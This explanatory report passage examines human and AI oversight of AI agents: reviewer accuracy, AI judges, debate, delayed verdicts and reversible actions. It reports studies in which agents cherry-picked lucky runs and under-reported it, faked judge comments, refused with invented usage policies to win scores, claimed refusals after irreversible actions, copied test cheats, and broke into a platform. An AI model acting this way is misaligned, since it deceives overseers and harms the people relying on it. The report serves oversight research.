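Two studies from 2026 tested careful expert judgement of long, difficult work. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

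The reviewers rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of problem from inside a model, all unsuccessful, and concluded that no method could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had begun with more impressive claims and dropped them when the results didn't support them.

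This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the reviewers. They already knew a good answer to the question, and nobody had trained the agents on the reviewers' scores. They also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Even so, one reviewer complained that dense writing and too many caveats hid what the agent had done. The wider team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records, according to its shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026).

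Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found more misleading work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new training method. The better result achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. One described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other model's write-up didn't mention them.

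This is the selection problem from the start of the section, where the error is random variation between runs. If a useless method's results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average look 1.5 points better than the method is. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but the omissions meant people had to check every result.

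The researchers caught the problem because they could read the models' full records. A reviewer who saw only the write-ups would have found it harder to catch. Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its staff's regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% by the standards Epoch applies to people, and grading them took more work than grading most standard tests.

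### Better judgements or weaker search

The simplest reply from defenders of approval is to give reviewers more time. If this halved the spread of their errors, the value of the proposal they rate highest out of 1,000 would rise from 2.3 to 2.9, the same gain as from averaging the ratings of four independent reviewers.

Wen and colleagues' reading task offers some support. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so people could solve these problems when they had enough time. But those people weren't reading a model's argument for the wrong answer. One of the reward models had also learned from judges with no time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because the judges made mistakes or because the reward model imitated them badly.

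Smaller steps would give a reviewer less to check at once. The best evidence that this helps is OpenAI's work on mathematics, where judging each step identified correct solutions more often than judging final answers did. In mathematics, though, a reviewer can usually check a step from what came before it. Smaller steps don't help with harmful combinations of steps and may make them harder to find. A job of 10 steps has 45 pairs of steps that might interact badly, while the same job in 100 steps has 4,950. A very small step may also look no different from the million similar proposals in Byrnes's objection.

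Some developers ask people to compare two proposals instead of scoring each one. The difference between the two scores is

(value 1 − value 2) + (error 1 − error 2).

Comparing two proposals cancels an overseer's error if it affects both equally, as when the overseer overrates every database change by 0.2. An error that affects only one proposal, such as one caused by a false claim in its explanation, remains, and a strong optimiser gains by finding such errors. Wen and colleagues' second reward model was trained on comparisons, and people's approval of wrong answers still rose by about as much as with the first. In Lang and colleagues' results, which also concern comparisons, the agent still learned to hide its errors.

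The remaining reply is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Developers often do this with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's choices from those of the original model. Such a limit can help, as Kwa and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's true performance began to fall once training had moved it beyond a certain point.

They also prove that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. The overseer described earlier overrates one proposal in 100 by more than 10 points and one in 10,000 by more than 100. By the same rule, this overseer overrates one in ten billion by more than 100,000. If an agent behaved just as before, except that it chose one of those rare proposals for one action in 10,000, its average score would rise by at least 10 points but its work would be no better. The KL divergence would be only about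 0.001, because the agent almost never does anything unusual.

With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the score, so the penalty restrains the agent. But it also restrains useful search, so a developer who wants approval to work for strong optimisers gives up some of the agent's usefulness. In the example with normal errors, cutting the search from 1,000 proposals to 10 reduces the winning proposal's error from 2.3 to 1.1, and its value falls by the same amount.

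### Whether an unhurried judge does better

Late feedback would let reviewers take their time, since no agent would be waiting for their feedback before continuing. None of these experiments varied how long people had to judge the same work, so the evidence that more time would improve their judgements is indirect.

The case is strongest for flaws that people can find with enough effort. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, which suggests that the time limit held some of them back. The Epoch AI researchers had time to go through the models' records, and found that the write-ups overstated some results.

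More time should help less with persuasion. AI lost its advantage over debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages, but either change could be responsible. Most of AI's effect had faded when they asked people again five to ten months later. Reviewers are unlikely to wait that long, and the experiments don't show how much fades in a day or a week.

When the overseer can't see a relevant fact, extra time helps only if they can look for it. An engineer with a free afternoon could try the installation again, but would learn nothing from rereading an empty log for a week. Experts who disagree can use the time to discuss the question, though they may still disagree afterwards. A reviewer needs to see the other steps to find harmful combinations.

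Removing the wait also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use the extra time. Someone with a queue of a hundred steps may approve them out of habit, as people do with a coding agent's commands. If reviewers did spend two hours on each step, the time it takes to notice the missing records from 29 February, reviewing 10,000 training episodes would take about 1,000 working years instead of 83.

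## Whether AI systems can stand in for the human judge

If an AI judge takes 30 seconds per step and a thousand copies run at once, they could judge the million steps in those 10,000 training episodes in a little over eight hours. An AI judge also makes it practical to hold every action for approval. If the agent takes 30 seconds to produce each step, waiting for approval lengthens the sales-report job from 50 minutes to 100.

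Developers would then have to trust the AI judge's scores. How far they can trust them depends partly on where human judgements enter the process.

### Judges that learn from examples or follow rules

The simplest AI judge is a reward model. It learns human judgement only from a sample of steps that people have scored, so it is most reliable for steps that resemble that sample. Training then leads the agent towards steps unlike those in the sample. Leike and colleagues give an example from Atari games, in which a new agent trained against a reward model that no longer learned from people. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. They recommend collecting human feedback throughout training, so that people can correct the flaws the agent finds.

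Another kind of judge is a language model that scores the agent's proposal against a list of written rules. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, called constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write the rules, and the model learned what the words mean from human writing. Changing a rule is much quicker than relabelling thousands of examples. For the sales report, one rule might forbid weakening a check to make a result pass. But the judge still has to recognise that loosening a check "to remove false alarms" may break that rule, a subtle kind of case that people find hard.

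### Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

Christiano's *amplification* tries to produce a judge that is better than any unaided person. It could work like this:

1. Developers train a first model to imitate a person's judgement after ten minutes of thought.
2. The person gets a harder step to judge, along with 20 copies of the model. They split the problem into questions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers into a score.
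3. Developers train a second model to imitate the scores of the person and the copies working together.
4. The person gets copies of the second model, and the process repeats.

If each model perfectly matched what it imitated, the second model would be equivalent to 210 minutes of thought, the third to 4,210 minutes and the fourth to about 1,400 hours. The person would still think for only ten minutes each time. The person makes the final decision on every training example, but the finished model scores steps on its own. The calculation assumes that people can divide hard judgements into ten-minute pieces.

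*Recursive reward modelling*, proposed by Leike and colleagues, uses training on rewards instead of imitation. People first train assistants on simple tasks, then use them to help evaluate a more capable agent, which later helps to evaluate the next one. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might have one assistant summarise the plot, another check the grammar and a third follow how the characters develop. People judge the assistants' work as well as the novel, but humans do a smaller share of the total work at each successive level.

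Leike and colleagues warn that the evaluation has to cover everything that matters, because the agent may change any neglected aspect in an undesirable way. In Ngo's example of a novel with hidden propaganda, someone would have to think to check for propaganda. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant could propose a list of things to check and another could look for gaps in it. Their scheme evaluates outcomes, but the same assistants could help an overseer evaluate proposed steps.

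In debate, a judge might struggle to find a flaw but recognise it once a critic points it out. If the agent's sorting function loses records dated 29 February, a critic could name the faulty line, and the judge could check it in a minute. The judge may be a person or a model that people have trained. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many pieces of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The number is very small in the paper's mathematical setting, so debate could save a lot of human time if the judge understands those pieces.

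### Byrnes's objection to a learned stand-in

In 2026 Byrnes returned to the two problems that Demski had left open, and explained why he doesn't think Christiano's methods solve them.

An agent would consider too many plans for people to review each one. A person going about their day considers several plans every second. Even an agent that considered one plan a second for 16 hours a day would consider about 21 million a year. At ten minutes per review, people would need about 1,750 working years to review a year's plans. Byrnes thinks that a useful amount of AI labour would require billions or trillions of evaluations, and that people couldn't read most of the plans because they would be in the agent's own internal terms. A learned imitation of the overseer therefore has to evaluate the plans, and the agent follows the imitation even where it differs from the real overseer.

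MONA requires less human feedback because the overseer scores only the step the agent finally proposes. But the agent still has to reject its other ideas, using what it has learned about the overseer's preferences. In effect, the policy contains a stand-in for the overseer, and training corrects this stand-in only when it leads to a bad proposal.

The second problem is that the overseer may not know enough to judge the agent's ideas. Byrnes imagines an agent that is inventing nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what this means, so a perfect imitation of the overseer wouldn't know either.

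Supporters of amplification would answer that the stand-in should imitate an overseer with help, who could ask one copy to explain the term, another to find evidence against the idea and a third to design a test that is easy to run. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating something is often easier than producing it. They compare this to a network problem in which a computer can take an extremely long time to find a round trip that visits every point exactly once, but can quickly check a proposed one. People would also keep supplying judgements, so training could correct the stand-in as it drifted.

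This answer works if the overseer can break an unfamiliar idea into questions that the copies can answer, but it may fail if the agent has spent months developing concepts that make sense only together. A thousand people with ten minutes each might not be able to judge a thesis in quantum physics, even if they shared notes. Byrnes's own objection is that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning new things as people do. He therefore expects Christiano's methods to produce systems too weak to matter much.

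Mistakes may also build up from one model to the next. If each round of amplification preserved 95% of sound judgements and corrected no earlier mistakes, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this would happen. They suggest using several assistants at once, or training some to look for mistakes. If developers could keep the errors within limits, they could argue that each agent was safe because the one before it was.

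### Learned approval in the camera game

Heath tested a small version of Byrnes's first problem by replacing exact approval in MONA's camera game with less reliable kinds. Heath turned the original code into a standard software package and added approval with random noise, approval with systematic mistakes, and approval from learned models. The learned approval for an action was

P(the agent does the task as intended) − P(the agent cheats),

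where two simple models, trained on examples of play, estimated the probabilities. In some versions, Heath also adjusted the estimates so that they better matched how often each outcome really happened.

| | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval seems to have removed almost all of the useful behaviour, but the first two rows come from the MONA team's published runs of about a million steps, whereas Heath's best run took 1,536 steps.

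The absence of cheating is also weak evidence because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of the results came from single runs on a four-by-four grid. Running both exact and learned approval for a million steps would show much more, because an agent that became competent might also learn to exploit the learned models.

### What agents learn from a fixed judge

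Experiments have trained language models long enough for this to happen. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems. An AI judge scored each solution without seeing the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) after 150 training steps on the judge's scores.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
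|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the largest judge, about fifteen times the size of the model it was judging, went from accepting 16% of the model's wrong answers at the start of training to accepting nearly half. In one example, the judge accepted a larger model's solution that was correct until the last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The smaller model didn't clearly improve when trained on correct answers either, so its lack of progress can't be due to the judge alone. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by about five percentage points when trained on correct answers, and didn't clearly improve with any judge.

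Agents can also learn tricks that fool judges stronger than the one they trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They taught smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models on the smaller judges' scores, and then had the large model grade the results.

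When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models got high scores from them but did worse with the large judge. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge gave the trained models high scores too. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. This worked even though the large judge's instructions included a rule meant to stop such tricks. On a public creative-writing test, usually judged by GPT-4.1, a small model trained this way beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

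Judges that reason also need a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues note that such a judge can need at least as much as the model in training, because it has to grade every answer the model writes.

Better training methods can reduce the damage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that added unnecessary brackets and HTML tags to fool a small judge, even though the judge had the correct answer in front of it. A penalty prevented much of this by steering training away from solutions where small changes to the model sharply change its reward. Training with the penalty and a weaker judge achieved the same results as training with a stronger judge and no penalty. However, the paper warns that the penalty could cause reward hacking when the reward is flawed in certain ways.

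### Adding a critic

A critic can make a judge harder to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with Shah as senior author. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

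Without a critic, the model learned to add fake comments from the judge to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge became worse at recognising wrong answers.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge voted eight times. If a share r of the votes went to the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer than it did without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Its accuracy also didn't fall as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop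 training.

Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Without a word limit, it won most debates by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

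Each solution counts as a single step, so the experiment is relevant to the kind of cheating that the overseer has to catch under MONA. It doesn't show whether a critic could help judge a step whose value depends on later events.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared judges that heard a critic with judges that heard only the agent defending its answer. They used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

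| Agent and critic | Judge | Problems each could solve alone | Judge's gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance. How much better the agent was at solving problems didn't predict whether the critic would help. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions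 before training begins.

People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for the wrong statement, didn't help. AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

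The study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the technology, which explains the low starting accuracy. Even after the debate, people were wrong about two times in five. Groups of people whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy, but making groups of AI judges larger did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### How large a gap a judge can bridge

A judge can fail because it is weak or because the agent is much more capable, and experiments rarely separate the two. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the agent exploited it faster, but weakening the judge also widened the capability gap between it and the agent. Wang tried to separate these effects by comparing twelve combinations of models and judges. How deeply a model fooled its judge depended on how well that judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones. In two comparisons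 planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. But twelve combinations were too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied weaker judges directly. They measured general ability on a scale like the one chess players use, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one they lose. Their models played four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to stop it:

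- In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge had to choose the right side.
- In Backdoor Code, a guard looked for hidden faults in a program.
- In Wargames, an AI system tried to escape from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. As in amplification, every stage has to work. If each of four stages succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed together only 41% of the time. With the best number of stages for a 400-point gap, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random wins half the debates. The rates generally fall as the gap grows.

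These estimates come from simple games and models that researchers told to misbehave, so the exact numbers may not apply to training. The differences between games are more informative. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard. Developers could look for tasks and methods of oversight where greater ability helps the judge more than the system being judged.

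Another option is to keep people involved but ask them easier questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a vague request for a website into a tree of small choices. The user picks or ranks options, or says that they don't know or don't care. The system uses the answers to decide what to ask next, then writes a detailed plan for the website. The researchers scored each plan by the share of the user's real requirements it met.

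The method raised the score from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 54% gain), from 0.503 to 0.670 with GPT-5, and from 0.565 to 0.618 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI system played the user in most of these tests, and the only real user worked on ten cases. The method helps people say what they want, which is easier than checking whether a strong agent has done it safely. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding, and they don't recommend it for safety-critical work.

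### Who checks the judge

Using a more capable AI system to check the judge isn't enough by itself, because the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled the large judge too. Before training, developers can test a judge for flaws they already know about, such as some judges' tendency to accept an answer that consists only of an opening bracket. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) took several such answers and multiplied how often a model produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. In every main run where the model exploited a flaw, it exploited the answer with the highest product first. However, the researchers had taught the model these tricks beforehand so that it would use them often enough to study. A strong optimiser could find tricks that developers don't know to test for.

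People can look for new tricks by reviewing a random sample of the judge's decisions. Suppose they review 100 steps for two hours each, which 25 people could do in a day. A sample of that size will include a common trick but probably miss a rare one. Rewarding a trick in training usually makes it more common, as happened with the comments that pretended to come from the judge. That makes the trick more likely to appear in a sample, though the reviewers still have to recognise it.

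Each review of the AI judge would take 200 hours of human work, compared with a thousand years for humans to judge every step. The reviewers still need sound judgement, but they apply it to the AI judge instead of to each step it scores. Until a review is finished, the agent may be learning from a faulty judge.

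## What can go wrong before a late verdict arrives

An agent that doesn't wait for its scores acts before anyone has judged what it does. When scores arrive late, the agent repeats a bad habit until training corrects it. It may also do damage before it is scored, and training it never to repeat the action won't undo that damage.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable failures

Christiano distinguished recoverable from unrecoverable ways an agent might manipulate its overseer. Telling the overseer a false story about its proposal is recoverable, because another AI system can rebut the story later. Threatening the overseer, or taking over the overseer's computer and registering its own approval, is unrecoverable, because a rebuttal comes too late or never reaches the overseer.

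The same division applies to ordinary actions. The company can undo a bad change to the sorting code if it kept the old version, but it cannot take back an email that sent confidential sales figures to a competitor.

Christiano later studied the case where every failure is recoverable, which he called *low stakes*. In this case, people care about the agent's average behaviour over a long time, and very little about any small number of its decisions. Developers can then keep collecting judgements and retraining, because the damage before the agent learns from a verdict is limited to about

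ρ × k,

where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions the agent makes before it learns. At 30 seconds per step, an agent takes about 20,000 steps in a week of continuous work. If one decision can cost at most $1, a week's delay risks $20,000. If one decision can cost $10,000, it risks $200 million.

Real agents can often do a lot of harm in one step. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in July 2026, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that review came after the harm. Sabin also reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

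### When it pays to wait

For a single action, let w be the cost of waiting for a verdict, p the chance that the action is bad, H the harm it does if it is, and u the share of that harm that people can undo after a late verdict. If the reviewer recognises every bad action, the expected costs are

holding the action: w

late review: p × H × (1 − u).

The reviewer's time costs the same either way. With some made-up but plausible figures, three actions compare as follows.

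| | Edit to the sorting code | Payment to a supplier | Email of sales figures to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Chance that the action is bad | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harm if it is | $2,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of harm that people can undo | 98% | 10% | 0% |
| Expected cost of late review | $2 | $180 | $250 |
| Cheaper choice | Late review | Hold | Hold |

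Holding the payment is worthwhile if at least one payment in 3,600 is bad. Holding and late review are closer in cost for the edit. If people could undo only 90% of the harm instead of 98%, late review would cost $10 and holding would be cheaper.

Holding an action for review prevents only the bad actions that the reviewer recognises, so it is worth less when the reviewer is poor. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate at which the testers stopped dangerous commands, holding the payment would be worth about $24 instead of $180.

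These figures treat each action separately and assume nothing changes while the verdict is pending. In practice, delay can reduce the share of harm that people can undo, make the verdict less reliable, or increase the number of bad actions.

### Later work that depends on a bad step

Suppose the agent changes the sorting at step 12, and at step 32 a reviewer finds that the change loses records. By then the agent has written tests, totals and a summary page that rely on the new sorting. It may now have to discard 21 steps, most of which were good work, instead of the one it would have lost if the reviewer had rejected the change before it took effect.

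*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of loss with agents that planned events, arranged travel and published reports using simulated tools. Partway through each job, the user changed the instructions so that they conflicted with something the agent had already done. Starting again discarded 11.4 completed steps on average. Another method went back only to the earliest conflicting action that the agent couldn't exactly undo, and offset it, for example by sending a correction or cancelling a booking. This discarded 0.8 steps and produced work of about the same quality, scoring 3.07 out of 5 compared with 3.17 for starting again. Agents that had the new instructions from the start scored 3.79.

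The method discards everything the agent did from the conflicting action onwards. It discarded an average of only 0.8 steps, so the new instructions usually arrived almost immediately after the conflict. If verdicts arrived late, the method would usually discard more.

Undoing a step can also destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, let someone else change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy, which erased both changes. Merging the versions kept the other person's change, but if both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide how to resolve them. In Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, when a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

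Reviewers may be tempted to approve a step because it is hard to undo. They could avoid this by scoring the step as if it were still a proposal, and deciding separately whether to keep it. For example, a company might keep a mediocre change because 20 later steps rely on it, but still train the agent not to propose such changes.

### A judge who has had time to change

Demski suggested letting today's overseer judge the plan. This protects less against manipulation when the verdict is late, because the agent has had time to deceive the overseer.

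Suppose the agent loosens the check on the report's totals. For the next month the report arrives on time, with a note from the agent explaining that the old check raised false alarms. When a reviewer considers the change, the sales team depends on prompt delivery and the reviewer has read the agent's explanation thirty times. The reviewer might have rejected the change a month earlier but now prefers to keep it.

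The agent may also affect what the reviewer sees. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 models, describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A reviewer who relied on the agent's account would not know there was an action to reject.

Using saved records and reviewers who have had no contact with the agent reduces both problems, but doesn't help if the agent has taken control of the review system. Holding every action until someone approves it gives better protection, because only approved actions can influence the next verdict. This protection is still incomplete, because the overseer may approve a manipulative action by mistake.

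### A growing queue

Unless an agent holds each action until its reviewers have judged it, it can get ahead of them by adding actions to their queue faster than they can clear it.

If the agent works day and night at 30 seconds a step, it takes 2,880 steps a day. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each step can review 960 in an eight-hour day. After five days, 9,600 steps are waiting and the next step won't get a verdict for ten working days. To keep up, the reviewers could spend no more than 3 minutes 20 seconds on each step. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the same problem with trading agents and suggests that an AI auditor could sort the records and draft findings for a person to sign off.

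Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give some idea of how superficial review can fail. They asked 80 people to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which broke the user's rules. People who saw only a short description typically took 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. People who also saw the user's rules and a full log of the agent's actions typically took 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. The second group also had more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

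A third group saw the same facts as the second, but arranged to show the action's consequences. They took 33 seconds and approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, though the improvement over the full log could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, organising the evidence better could shorten a queue without making reviews worse.

A strong optimiser could also learn to take questionable steps when the review queue is long. If it can tell that reviewers are busy, it can learn that a questionable step scores better then than when they are less busy. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, although it gives the optimiser no reason to lengthen the queue to benefit later steps.

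### Agents that copy before the verdict

A bad action can spread while its verdict is pending if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

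Rejecting the cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

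Developers should therefore avoid marking work as accepted while it waits for a verdict. But leaving work unlabelled doesn't always stop cheating from spreading. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see unlabelled code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another.

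Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the cheat was the only way to pass the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it in 84 attempts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models. They showed agents programs written by a model that had learned to cheat in training. GPT-5.5 copied the cheats less than 1% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 copied them up to 85% of the time.

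They also worked out when cheating spreads. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the tests before writing its own, and a small share x of those programs are cheats. About kx of the agents see a cheat. If θ is the chance that such an agent copies it, and u is the chance that an agent that sees no cheats writes a program that passes, the share of cheats among the next round's passing programs is about

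x × kθ / u.

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is above 1, where k is the number of programs an agent reads, θ is the chance of copying a cheat, and u is the fraction of the time agents solve the problem. If agents read five programs and have a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.6 on easy problems that they solve 80% of the time, so the cheat dies out. On hard problems that they solve 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.7, and the share of cheats grows nearly fivefold in three rounds. A late verdict is therefore most dangerous on difficult work, where good examples are scarce. In one set of chains on hard problems, later agents also added more persuasive comments to justify the cheat, which could make it harder for a reviewer to reject.

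Bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents outside such experiments. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents involved may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other.

### Holding only some actions

Waiting for a verdict is worthwhile before a payment but often not before a code edit, so developers can hold some actions and let the rest proceed. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, each with a default rule. The examples from the sales-report job are this report's own.

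| Class | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a log file | Act |
| Restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Rent a server that the company can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Change who can log in to the payroll system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email sales figures to a customer | Never act without approval |

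A version of this scheme, applied to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, would have asked for approval on about 22% of actions, almost exactly as often as a simple rule of asking before any change. If 22 of the hundred steps in the sales-report job each waited ten minutes, the job would take 4.5 hours rather than the 17.5 hours it would take if every step waited.

Agents can wait less if they do *provisional* work, which stays separate until someone approves it. The agent repairing the sales report could work on a copy of the code and data. In *Guarded Commits* (2026), the agent waits for human approval only before its changes enter the protected main version. A reviewer can reject the whole copy without harming the company's systems, though the agent still loses its later work. But a copy can't show how a customer would respond to an email, so this approach doesn't suit jobs that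 depend on other people's reactions.

Developers can also limit how many unreviewed steps the agent takes. If it must stop whenever m steps are awaiting a verdict, and reviewers start on each step immediately, the hundred-step job takes about 17.5/m hours, until m reaches 21 and the agent never has to wait. A limit of five gives three and a half hours, and ten gives one hour 45 minutes. The limit also prevents a long queue and keeps a rejection from wasting more than m steps.

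One of those steps could still be a disastrous payment, so a limit works best combined with holding irreversible actions for review. In Christiano's formula, holding the most harmful actions reduces ρ, and limiting unreviewed steps reduces k. If the agent can take ten unreviewed steps that each risk at most $50, at most $500 is at risk in total. Similarly, *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent whose operator can let some orders go through automatically within risk limits and require approval for others.

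This protection doesn't last if reviewers keep approving steps they don't understand. Christiano warned that even when every decision is low-stakes, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody can follow.

### Who decides what is reversible

Under all of these arrangements, someone must decide which actions people can undo. The agent is a poor choice because it may benefit from a particular answer. The developers of its tools can label each tool, but people disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. Their labels differed from those implied by the tool developers' descriptions for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter.

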